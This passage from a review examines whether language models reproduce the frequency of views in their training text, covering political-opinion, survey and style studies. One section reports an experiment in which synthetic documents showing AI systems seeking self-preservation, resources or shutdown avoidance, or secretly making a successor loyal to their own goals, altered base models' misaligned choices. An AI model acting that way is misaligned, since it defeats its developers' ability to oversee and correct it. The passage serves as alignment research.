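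The correlation averaged 0.88 across model-dataset pairs. It was 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma, so at least one model shows this correlation before post-training. For Pythia and the Pile it was 0.66, which is not statistically significant.

### What those correlations can establish

With only eight issues, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The standard approximate confidence interval runs from 0.61 to 0.99 for Olmo's correlation of 0.92, and from −0.08 to 0.93 for Pythia's 0.66. These intervals overlap too much to tell whether Pythia follows its corpus less closely than Olmo.

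The coding of the issues is a more serious problem. Support is the left-leaning position on four issues, and opposition is on the other four. A corpus or model that leans left on every issue will therefore have four positive scores and four negative ones. If a model leaned left by the same amount on every issue, despite the differences between 58 percent and 80 percent in the table, its scores would still correlate with the Dolma scores at about 0.93, slightly above the correlation for the real Olmo model.

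The high correlation thus shows that Olmo and its corpus both lean left, but not that Olmo leans further left on the environment than on migration because its corpus does. Coding every issue so that a higher score is more left-leaning would remove this effect. The uniform model would then have eight identical scores, with no variation to correlate, and a real model would get a high correlation only if its lean varied across issues as the corpus's does.

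It is also hard to tell whether a model follows its own corpus or web text in general, because different documents from the web contain much the same mixture of opinion. Ceron and colleagues chose models whose pretraining corpora overlap little, but found that the corpora still correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997. A model that correlates with one of those two at 0.92 must correlate with the other at between 0.89 and 0.95.

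The corpora are too similar for a good test of whether a more left-leaning corpus produces a more left-leaning model. The Pile has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents among the pretraining sets, yet Pythia, which was trained on it, leans left least clearly. This is weak evidence against a link, because many of Pythia's answers were invalid, as one might expect from an older base model given a questionnaire. The ranking of the corpora also depends on the measure. By the stance counts in the table, the Pile leans left slightly less than Dolma on seven of the eight issues.

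### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) used more questions and also compared the corpus with public opinion. They started from a survey about 32 US Supreme Court decisions, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. For each question, between 1,500 and 2,158 people said whether they agreed with the Court.

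For each case, the researchers searched five public corpora for keywords and the names of the parties. For *Baze v. Rees*, in which the Court allowed execution by lethal injection, they used "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees". They kept the shorter documents, mostly under 4,000 words, which left between 57 and 2,005 documents per case in Dolma. Meta's Llama 3 70B then scored each document from 1 (strongly against the decision) to 5 (strongly supportive) or marked it as unrelated. On a sample of a few dozen documents, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's, close to the 0.76 between two humans.

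The researchers asked eight models about each case in six prompt formats, drawing five answers per format at temperature 1. A model's score for each case was the share of its 30 answers that agreed with the Court. The scores of two versions of Olmo, which were trained on Dolma, correlated with the corpus at 0.63 and 0.57 over the 32 cases. Both correlations are highly significant, though the higher one accounts for only about 40 percent of the variation in the model's scores.

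Most models had no significant correlation with surveyed opinion. A corpus and the public can differ widely, as they did on *Baze v. Rees*. In the survey, 79 percent of respondents agreed with the decision, while the documents retrieved from Dolma averaged 2.25 on the five-point scale, on the side opposing the decision. In formal tests, both Olmo models and OpenAI's GPT-4o correlated more strongly with Dolma than with the human groups. For Llama 3 70B, the correlations with a related corpus (0.53) and with Democratic respondents (0.48) were too close to distinguish.

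This study largely avoids the coding problem because it codes questions by agreement with the Court, whose decisions were sometimes liberal and sometimes conservative. The Dolma documents supported both kinds of decision about equally, at roughly 3.4 on average. A uniform left-wing lean in the model would not by itself reproduce that pattern, so the correlation is better evidence that models track a corpus from question to question.

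It is still hard to tell one corpus from another. Six of the eight models, including GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, correlated significantly with each of Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR. Xu and colleagues suggest that these corpora have similar political leanings. The scoring method may also contribute to the agreement, because Llama 3 70B both scored the documents and answered the survey questions. If its opinions affected how it scored the documents, the corpus scores would shift toward the opinions of language models like it. The check against human labels reduces this concern but involves too few documents to settle it.

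Every model in the study had also been post-trained. The researchers cite earlier work in which post-training shifted opinions only a little, and they found no significant correlation between Olmo's answers and its post-training data. But that data contained relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in one set and 10 in the other, so they had few cases to compare. The results are about assistants, and they apply to base models only if post-training left the relevant opinions mostly unchanged.

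### Correlation and calibration

Even if these problems were solved, an almost perfect correlation between a base model and its own corpus over hundreds of questions would not show that the model matches the frequency of views. Correlation measures whether the model's answers rise and fall with the corpus, but not by how much or from what level.

Take five issues on which 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75 percent of a corpus favours some policy, and four imaginary models.

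| | Share in favour on the five issues | Correlation with corpus | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 | | |
| Model that matches | 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 | 1.0 | 0 points |
| Model that amplifies | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 1.0 | 15 points |
| Model that takes the minority side | 25, 30, 35, 40, 45 | 1.0 | 30 points |
| Model that matches with some noise | 60, 55, 70, 65, 75 | 0.8 | 4 points |

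The amplifying model doubles every majority's lead over 50 percent, so the minority view disappears on the last issue. The next model favors the minority view on every issue. Both correlate perfectly with the corpus, while the noisy model, which comes much closer to matching the corpus frequencies, has a correlation of only 0.8.

A better test would check calibration, as Nakkiran and colleagues did with trivia. A researcher would plot the model's shares against the corpus's shares and fit a line. Frequency matching requires a slope of 1 and no overall shift, while the amplifying model has a slope of 2.

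Testing whether a model's opinions match their shares in the corpus requires much more accurate measurements than testing for a correlation. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 percent of the documents on each side as belonging to the other. A true majority of 80 percent then appears as 74 percent (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20), and a model that matches the true figure appears to amplify the majority by six percentage points.

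The scores in the two studies are also poorly suited to testing whether a model mirrors how often views appear. Xu and colleagues averaged the strength of support in the documents, so a corpus in which everyone mildly supports a decision scores 4, as does one in which three quarters strongly support it and one quarter strongly oppose it. Ceron and colleagues did count sides, but they compared documents about a broad policy with a model's reactions to specific statements. A writer who favours environmental protection may still reject a particular fuel tax. If 80 percent of the documents supported a policy and the model agreed with 90 percent of the statements, the model might be amplifying the majority view, or the statements might just be easy to agree with.

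### Amplification ratios for style

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compares how often 24 features of writing style, such as semicolons, bullet points and the phrase "in conclusion", appear in a model's output and in a sample of human-written text. It divides the first frequency by the second to get an amplification ratio, which is above 1 when the model overuses a feature and below 1 when it underuses it.

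For base models, which the study reports separately, the average ratio across the features was 1.13 for a small Pythia model, 2.9 for Mistral 7B, 4.0 for Llama 3.2 3B, 8.1 for Olmo 2 1B and 12.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" 178 times as often as the human text did. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that base models are far from frequency matching, at least in style.

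However, the averages are hard to interpret. Rare features dominate them, because dividing by a very low frequency in human text gives a huge ratio. Large errors in opposite directions can also average out to a ratio close to 1. The Pythia model averaged 1.13 but was off by more than 10 percent on 15 of the 24 features. The ratios also depend on which human text is used for comparison. Markdown headers, a way of marking headings in plain text, were about 800 times rarer in the sample from Dolma than in the one from the Pile, so the same output would get a ratio about 800 times higher against Dolma. Mahapatra used the Pile as a stand-in for the Llama and Mistral corpora, which are not public.

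The prompts were also unlike most of the corpus. There were only 15, all requests for expository prose, such as a detailed analysis of the benefits and drawbacks of remote work. Essays on such topics contain far more headings and summing-up phrases than a random web page. Mahapatra calls this "context shift" and argues that the models have learned the right conditional probabilities and that the prompts select a narrow slice of them. A second proposed cause is that once a feature such as a list appears in the text, more of the same becomes likely to follow.

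An example with invented numbers shows how much context can matter. Suppose that 2 percent of a corpus consists of essays, and that "in conclusion" appears in 20 percent of the essays and 0.2 percent of the other documents. The phrase then appears in about 0.6 percent of all documents. A model that imitates the essays perfectly will use it in 20 percent of its own essays, about 34 times the overall rate, even though it matches the rate in the corpus's essays exactly. Comparing the model's outputs with essays from the corpus would show how much amplification remains after accounting for context, but the study compared them only with the corpus as a whole. Its results count against the claim that outputs follow overall frequency, but they do not test whether outputs follow frequency within a given context.

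### When mentions do not predict preferences

The clearest mismatch between a count and a model's preferences comes from a study of news sources, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 12 post-trained models pairs of articles with the same content but different outlets named as the source, and asked which article better met journalistic standards. Many of the models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured some outlets over others.

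The preferences also affected choices between real articles. For each of 3,855 news events, the researchers gave models one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlet names, so that right-leaning articles appeared under left-leaning names, the models' choices shifted noticeably toward the articles with the favoured names.

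To see whether pretraining could explain the rankings, Khan and colleagues searched ten widely used corpora for documents containing both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the rankings. Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high.

This result rules out the crude hypothesis that a model prefers whatever its corpus mentions most in connection with quality. It is weak evidence about the frequency of views, because the search counted documents regardless of what they said about an outlet. An article accusing an outlet of abandoning journalistic standards counted the same as one praising it, so an outlet could score highly because it was often criticised. A fair test would count favourable and unfavourable judgments separately. It would also need the models' actual training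 data, for which the ten corpora are only candidates.

The same study contains evidence that a single overall count could not explain the preferences. When models chose papers for a university reading list, they favoured the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for papers about health, but only 19 percent of the time for papers about computer vision. The journal's reputation in the corpus is the same in both cases. Conditional frequency would produce this pattern, but a model that had learned what each journal publishes would behave the same way.

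### Opinions by type of source

For political opinions, the two kinds of frequency can differ widely even within one corpus. In the earlier version of their study, Ceron and colleagues traced the documents in Olmo 2's data to their source websites. Among the most common sites, established news outlets supplied 14 percent of the left-leaning documents in the midtraining mix and 1 percent of the right-leaning ones. Blogs supplied 7 percent of the left-leaning documents and 21 percent of the right-leaning ones.

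Applying these shares to the totals of 10,537 left-leaning and 3,374 right-leaning documents gives roughly 1,475 left-leaning and 34 right-leaning documents from the news outlets, a ratio of more than 40 to 1. The blogs split almost evenly, with about 740 left-leaning and 710 right-leaning documents. The overall ratio of 3 to 1 is therefore far from the ratio for either kind of source. The two kinds of source differ less in the main pretraining corpus, where the same calculation gives about 4 to 1 for news outlets and 2 to 1 for blogs.

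If a base model follows conditional frequency, a prompt written like the opening of a newspaper column should therefore produce left-leaning continuations much more reliably than one written like a personal blog. The questionnaires in both political studies resemble neither, so their correlations cannot show whether models follow conditional or overall frequency.

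## Studies that compare base models with surveyed populations

Most developers keep their training data secret, so researchers often compare a model with surveyed people instead of with its corpus. Surveys are useful for this because specialists have already written and tested the questions, thousands of people have answered them, and pollsters record details such as each respondent's age, income and party. Most of the questions are multiple choice, so a researcher can measure the probability that a model gives to each answer letter.

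But the share of people who hold a view can differ from the share of documents that express it. In the earlier example, 90 percent of people but only 31 percent of documents supported a custom. A model that matched its corpus perfectly would appear to be off by 59 points when compared with the public, while a model that supported the custom 90 percent of the time would appear perfect despite departing from its corpus. A mismatch with the public therefore does not refute frequency matching, nor does a match confirm it. Comparing a model with the public and comparing it with its corpus can also give conflicting results, as they did for Xu and colleagues. Researchers can still use surveys to test whether a base model's answers change with the speaker described in the prompt, as conditional frequency predicts.

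### The first comparisons with polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 questions in 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American pollster. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and treated the probabilities each model gave to the answer letters as its distribution of opinion. They then scored how closely each distribution matched the answers of 60 demographic groups, with 1 as a perfect match.

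All four base models came closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that these models might imitate a similar pool of writers, since they all learned from snapshots of the internet. OpenAI's post-trained models came closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people, while AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models. But the differences between groups were small. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.801 for similarity to people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 for similarity to those earning $100,000 or more. For the post-trained text-davinci-003, the scores were 0.692 and 0.708. It matched every income group less well than davinci, partly because it typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer.

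*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries, with 2,556 questions from two international surveys. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of speakers of those languages. The study is only weak evidence about pretraining, because it tested one post-trained model from Anthropic and no base model. The researchers did vary the amount of training on human feedback, and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. That would fit the leaning already being present after pretraining.

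### Choosing an answer by its position

The groups that base models seemed to resemble may have little to do with who wrote the corpus. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey on topics such as sex, income and health insurance. All the models had a substantial bias in how often they chose option A, regardless of its content, and the smaller ones chose it most of the time. GPT-2 could seem to represent a population with far too many men or far too many women, depending on whether "male" or "female" came first.

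To remove this bias, the researchers averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options. The base models' averages were then close to uniform on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. A model that always picks A would produce the same result, because each answer is listed as option A equally often.

A model that gives uniform answers can falsely seem to resemble groups whose own answers are close to evenly split. Suppose that 55 percent of one group and 85 percent of another choose the first of two answers. A model that has learned nothing and splits its answers evenly is 5 points from the first group and 35 from the second, so it seems to represent the first group much better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew polls. Compared with other income, political and religious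 groups, people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics gave answers closest to uniform. Compared with other age and marital groups, people over 65 and the widowed gave answers furthest from uniform, and both were among the groups that Santurkar and colleagues had found poorly represented.

Santurkar and colleagues checked that their findings held when they shuffled the answer options. That check rules out an effect of one particular order but not this explanation, because shuffling makes the answers of a model that chooses by position more uniform. Their result for base models is therefore poor evidence about whose writing the corpus contains.

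Newer base models have the same problem. An appendix to *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports how three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered six sets of opinion questions with numbered options. Americans divide on these questions by party, education or religion. For every model and set, the first option was the most probable answer on at least 94.9 percent of the questions, and in 13 of the 18 pairs of model and set it was the most probable on all of them. Liu and colleagues concluded that these outputs could not be interpreted as value preferences and left them out of their analysis.

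Recording only the most probable option, as greedy decoding does, can make a mild preference look absolute. But even if the models only mildly preferred the first option, the content of the questions almost never had enough effect to make another option more probable.

These results weaken claims that base models are politically neutral. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) found that base models' answers to political questions looked neutral, and suggested that pretraining might contribute little to chatbots' preferences. It added that the answers were often incoherent, and that forcing a model to pick from a list left open whether chatbots' leanings came from the corpus and emerged only after fine-tuning. Because base models so often choose answers by their position in the list, this caveat now seems more important than the neutral scores.

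Political test scores are also hard to interpret because a score near the centre can come from moderate views, from guessing, or from ignoring the questions. The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, uses 62 propositions to place people on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed its scoring by submitting 372 sets of random answers. Random answers land exactly in the centre on average, and the variances in the paper imply a typical deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social one. A model that always picks the first option also averages out to the centre once the options are reordered. The study covered post-trained models, but the scoring works the same way for base models.

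Reordering the options is still worthwhile because it stops a preference for a position from looking like a preference for a view, but it does not recover how often the model supports the view when it answers based on content. Suppose a model picks the first of two options 70 percent of the time regardless of content, and in the remaining 30 percent it supports a policy 80 percent of the time. It will support the policy in 94 percent of its answers when support is listed first and 24 percent when it is listed second. The average is 59 percent, which looks close to balanced. If the model's content-based answers matched its corpus exactly, a plot of its measured shares against the corpus's shares would have a slope of only 0.3, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model understated every majority.

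Something similar may have affected the count-based studies. Ceron and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model leaned in the same directions as its post-trained versions, with no significant stance on two of the eight issues. They attribute the weak stances of base models in general to difficulty following the prompt. If they are right, a model that shows a weak stance on a questionnaire may lean more strongly in its ordinary text.

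### Letting base models answer in their own words

The most informative comparison so far is the August 2026 study *Emulate or Estimate?*, which avoids answer letters. It distinguishes emulation from estimation. In emulation, a model answers as one person at a time, and the researchers combine many answers into a distribution. In estimation, they ask the model directly what percentage of people would choose each option. Frequency matching is a claim about emulation. A model could be good at estimation because its corpus contains reports of opinion polls, whatever the balance of opinion in the rest of the text.

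The researchers took 59 questions on economic issues, each with four options, from a Pew survey of September 2019. They tested three pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained counterpart. One pair was from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two were from the open Olmo 3 family. In one of the seven conditions, the prompt did not describe the speaker. In the others, it described the speaker as a Democrat, a Republican, very liberal, very conservative, Protestant or upper-income.

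The researchers gave each base model an interview transcript that stopped just before the participant's reply. Earlier in the transcript, the participant described themselves, for example by saying "I am a Democrat." The researchers instructed the post-trained models to answer as such a person. Every model produced 100 replies per question without seeing the four answer options, and another language model, the judge, then matched each reply to an option or marked it as unusable.

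An interview is a more natural prompt for a base model than a list of lettered options, because pretraining corpora contain many interviews. With this prompt, the relevant frequency is how often people express a view in published interviews. Those people may not resemble a random sample of Americans.

The main measure of error was total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A distance of 0.25 means that 25 of every 100 answers would have to move to another option to make the distributions equal. The study also used Wasserstein distance, which measures how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move, so confusing "strongly agree" with "agree" counts as a smaller error than confusing it with "strongly disagree". The table shows the average errors over the seven conditions.

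| Model | Emulation, total variation | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 |
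| Uniform guess (25% for each option) | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 |

In emulation, the base model came closer to the human answers than its post-trained counterpart on both measures in all 21 comparisons (three model pairs in seven conditions). The post-trained models tended to give similar replies to the same question. Any two of their replies shared 8 to 14 times as many word pairs as two replies from the base model, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

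The base models beat a uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance, so their misplaced answers usually fell near the right option. On total variation distance, they beat it in only 11. All three base models beat the uniform guess for Democrats and for very liberal people, but none did for Republicans or very conservative people.

Most of the contrast between Democrats and Republicans comes from the uniform guess, so it doesn't show that base models have learned liberal opinion and not conservative opinion. The uniform guess had an error of 0.325 for Democrats and 0.250 for Republicans, because Republicans' answers were more evenly spread. The base models' average errors were closer together, at 0.252 for Democrats and 0.288 for Republicans, and closer still for very liberal and very conservative people, at 0.269 and 0.279. The models were therefore somewhat less accurate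 about Republicans, but the count of 11 wins out of 21 mostly reflects how evenly each group's answers were spread.

Some of the measured error is unrelated to what the models learned. On average, the judge could use 79 to 87 percent of the base models' replies, or roughly 80 per question. With so few replies, even a model that matched the public perfectly would show an average distance of about 0.07 by chance. The judge also made mistakes, agreeing with a member of the research team on 74 percent of a sample of 200 replies. Opinions may also have changed between the 2019 survey and the models' training data, which extends to 2024 or 2025. The true errors are probably a little smaller than those in the table, but an error of 0.25 would still be far from zero.

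The researchers also tested Qwen3 models of several sizes with the older method, which reads the probabilities of answer letters. Base models again did better than post-trained ones at every size, but the 14B base model barely beat a uniform guess. When the same model answered in free text, its Wasserstein error was clearly lower than a uniform guess's. A researcher using only answer letters would have concluded that the model had learned almost nothing about economic opinion.

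### How far the described speaker matters

The differences between groups are more useful than the average errors for telling whether a model follows overall or conditional frequency. A model that followed only overall frequency would give the same answers for Democrats and Republicans, apart from chance variation.

*Emulate or Estimate?* measured the distance between each pair of the six described groups, both in the human answers and in each model's answers. In the base models, the pairs that were far apart tended to be the same as in the human answers, with rank correlations from 0.61 to 0.75, but the distances were about 70 percent as large. In the post-trained models, the rank correlations were lower, from 0.35 to 0.59, and the distances were about twice the human ones, which the researchers consider consistent with stereotyping.

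The base models' answers depend on who is speaking, and in roughly the right way. This is good evidence against the overall-frequency hypothesis, at least for economic opinions and speakers who state their politics, income or religion. The evidence for the conditional hypothesis is weaker, because nobody has counted what Democrats and Republicans say about these 59 questions in the models' corpora. Olmo 3's training data is public, so researchers could do this count for two of the three pairs.

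One possible reading of the 70 percent figure, which is not a finding of the study, is that the models are not fully convinced by the description of the speaker. Suppose that 80 percent of one group and 30 percent of another support a policy, and that the groups are equally large, so that 55 percent support it overall. A model that gives a weight of 0.7 to the named group and 0.3 to the general mix will produce

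0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 55 = 72.5 percent for the first group, and
0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 55 = 37.5 percent for the second.

The gap shrinks from 50 points to 35. An ideal predictor could also produce a smaller gap if a short statement such as "I am a Democrat" left some doubt about what kind of text it was predicting.

Other explanations fit the results just as well. If 30 percent of the replies were random, the two groups would come out at 71 and 36 percent, and the gap would again be 35 points. Errors by the judge would also make the groups look more alike. Sampling error has the opposite effect, since two batches of 80 replies will differ somewhat even when they come from the same distribution, so the underlying differences may be smaller than 70 percent of the human ones. Longer descriptions of the speaker would help separate these explanations, because they should widen the gap if the model was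 unsure who was speaking but would have little effect on random replies.

### Knowing a distribution and producing it

The order mostly reverses in estimation, where post-trained models were more accurate than base models in two of the three pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger post-trained model from Anthropic that the study tested only on this task, had the lowest error at 0.142. Base models also did reasonably well, so pretraining already gives models some knowledge of how opinion divides.

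A model that can describe a distribution may still fail to sample from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave models a target distribution in the prompt, such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and asked for one draw at a time. After 200 draws for each of five targets, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.19 to 0.20 for three base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for their post-trained versions. The base models were clearly better but still unreliable, and all three failed on both of the uneven distributions over five options.

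The experiment is an imperfect guide to how base models continue ordinary text, because it instructs them to make a random draw and base models follow instructions poorly. It still suggests some caution in interpreting differences between a base model's answers and a survey or corpus. The model may have learned the wrong proportions, or it may have learned the right ones but failed to reproduce them in response to that prompt.

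Post-trained models describe the distribution of a population's answers more accurately than they reproduce it by answering as individual people, and the gap is large enough to change a survey's conclusions. Jang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer Pew questions 50 times as the same described person, and it gave the same answer every time for 57 percent of the combinations of person and question. When they combined its answers as 100 different people, the distance from the real survey was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when they asked the model to describe the distribution directly.

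### Measuring leanings without a questionnaire

Researchers can also measure how well a base model predicts text from different political camps, without asking it any questions. Lerner and Yvon did this in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), using party programmes and parliamentary speeches in dozens of languages. They chose the method partly because Labat and colleagues had found that base models' survey answers varied too much with the wording of the prompt to reveal a leaning.

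Lerner and Yvon compared the models' training loss, measured in bits, on texts of similar length. The Llama 3.1 70B base model, for example, had an average loss of 521 bits on speeches by Portugal's Socialist Party and 592 on those by the far-right party Chega. They also ranked five families of parties by how predictable their programmes were in each of ten languages, giving 4 points for first place and none for last. If no family had an advantage, each would average 2. With the five base models they tested, social democratic parties averaged between 3.0 and 3.3 points, and nationalist and radical-right parties between 0.4 and 0.7.

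Base models that look neutral on a questionnaire can therefore treat political texts very differently. Lerner and Yvon regard equal predictability as the standard of fairness, but a model that matches frequencies should predict common kinds of text better. Their result would be expected if social democratic language were more common in the corpora. It could also arise if social democrats wrote in a more conventional style or on more familiar subjects. A test of frequency matching also has to measure which opinions a model produces when the prompt doesn't specify a speaker, which is different from how well it predicts a party's speeches.

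## Experiments that change how much of a view is in the training text

If a model favors the views that are more common in its training text, the text may be the cause. Comparisons between existing models can't show this, because web corpora are too similar to one another. Researchers can test it by changing one part of the training text, keeping the rest, and training a new model on the result.

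Frequency matching predicts how far the answers should move. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents on some question, and 400 of them take one side. Adding 100 documents on that side raises its share from 40 to 45 percent, and adding 1,000 raises it to 70 percent. Adding 1,000 documents on the opposite side lowers it to 20 percent. The prediction depends on how much relevant text the corpus already held, which most experiments do not measure.

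### Good and bad behaviour by AI systems

A lot of fiction, journalism and research describes machines that deceive their makers, resist being switched off or seize power. A base model trained on this writing might give its own AI characters the same habits. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters on roughly 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. The first model learned from an unfiltered web corpus. For the second, the researchers removed the 9.3 percent of pretraining documents that matched a list of AI-related terms and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The remaining two models learned from the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of all tokens, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

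The test had 4,174 questions. Each states that the model is an AI, describes a situation and offers two actions. One action is "misaligned", which typically means that it helps the AI preserve itself, gain resources or avoid shutdown against its developers' wishes. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. For each of 2,671 questions, the researchers generated about 2,800 bad and 2,800 good documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. They generated none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over to those questions.

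Tice and colleagues included multiple-choice questions in midtraining and averaged results over both orders of the options to keep base models from choosing by position. The base models then chose the first option between 40 and 60 percent of the time on most prompts.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. It also includes models that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of which were synthetic. The last column shows results for post-trained versions given no special instructions about how to behave.

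| Text about AI | Synthetic tokens | Matching questions | Held-out questions | Matching questions, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered out | none | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Left as it was | none | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Bad examples throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad examples in midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Bad examples at the end | 0.5 billion | 74% | 68% | 46% |
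| Good examples throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Good examples in midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Good examples at the end | 0.5 billion | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Training text about AI affects how a base model answers when the prompt casts it as an AI. Adding examples of good AI behavior cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent, and the examples worked almost as well on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. Ordinary web text about AI seems to push the other way, since the model made misaligned choices 31 percent of the time when that text was filtered out and 45 percent when it was left in. This comparison is less clean because the filter was deliberately broad and also removed material on software, biology and military affairs.

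The researchers trained each model once, at a computing cost of about $35,000, so they could not estimate how much results would vary if they repeated the same training. A gap of 36 points is unlikely to be chance. The rise from 45 to 51 percent with bad examples is much less certain, especially since scores on the held-out questions did not change.

### Equal additions with unequal effects

The synthetic documents made up only one percent of the corpus, but they may have been a large share of its text on any one scenario. They averaged about 740 tokens, so there were about two million tokens of good or bad examples for each matching question. Few natural documents are likely to discuss an AI choosing its successor's loyalties. The five billion synthetic tokens in pretraining were equivalent to 11 percent of everything the broad filter caught, which was about 46 billion tokens.

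The researchers' main analysis does not include the ratio of good to bad AI behaviour in the natural text, so it cannot test frequency matching directly. They labelled 529 documents by hand to check the filter. Of these, 230 showed AI misbehaviour or conflict between humans and other intelligent beings, while natural examples of well-behaved AI were rare. But the researchers had searched for documents of this kind, so the proportions are weak evidence about the corpus as a whole.

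The two additions still allow a partial check, because they were nearly the same size. The check assumes that the unfiltered model's 45 percent matches the share of bad behaviour in the relevant text, and that synthetic documents count the same as natural ones. To lower that share to 9 percent, the good examples would have to amount to four times the relevant natural text. An equal quantity of bad examples should then have raised it to 89 percent, but the model scored 51 percent. That score implies that the bad examples amounted to only about an eighth of the relevant natural text. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 30, so no single amount of natural text fits both results.

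One possible reason, which the study does not test, is that the good examples agree with much of the rest of the corpus. The filtered model had seen little text about AI but still chose the aligned action on 69 percent of matching questions and 78 percent of held-out ones, presumably drawing on text about how people and institutions behave. If such text does affect how the model answers questions about AI, bad examples have to outweigh far more text than just the documents about AI.

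The timing of the documents also mattered. The model trained on bad examples only in midtraining received the same midtraining text as the one trained on them throughout. The second model differed only in having already trained on another five billion tokens of bad examples, yet it made fewer misaligned choices (51 percent, compared with 67 percent). Its rate also fell early in midtraining, although the proportion of bad examples had not changed, and the researchers had no explanation. Unlike an ideal network, for which the order of the corpus would make no difference, a real one can partly lose what it learned early, so counting every document equally may give a wrong estimate of what the finished model has retained.

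Resemblance to the test seems to matter more than the number of well-behaved AIs in the corpus. Tice and colleagues separately tried adding 880 million tokens of out-of-copyright fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories did much less than a smaller quantity of documents about high-stakes decisions. The researchers suggest that the documents' closeness to the test questions may be the main reason, but note that many of the stories' tokens go to plot and scenery. Documents can help without sharing a question's scenario, since answers to the held-out questions also improved. The effect on broad personality traits such as extraversion was small.

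Post-training changed the order of the models. The model given bad examples throughout now made misaligned choices 27 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the unfiltered baseline. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 21 and 34 percent. Tice and colleagues, citing earlier work on toxic text, suggest that exposure to undesirable behaviour early in training makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training. This is consistent with the results for the models that saw bad examples only late, which stayed above the baseline at 45 and 46 percent, but there was only one run of each model. The model given good examples throughout got slightly worse, from 9 to 13 percent. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which concern deception and power-seeking, and the post-training data, which mostly teaches a model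 to refuse harmful requests.

### Partisan news and state media

In earlier experiments, Feng and colleagues (2023) further pretrained existing language models on partisan news and social media. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), they found that pretrained models reflect the political biases of their training text, and that these biases carry over to tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation.

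State media is a useful case because a government can supply a large amount of text with one point of view. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), first searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for Chinese state-coordinated text. They found that 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, closely matched articles that the state had scripted or curated. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24 percent for some keywords. State-coordinated material is therefore much more common in text that resembles a question about Chinese politics than in the Chinese text overall.

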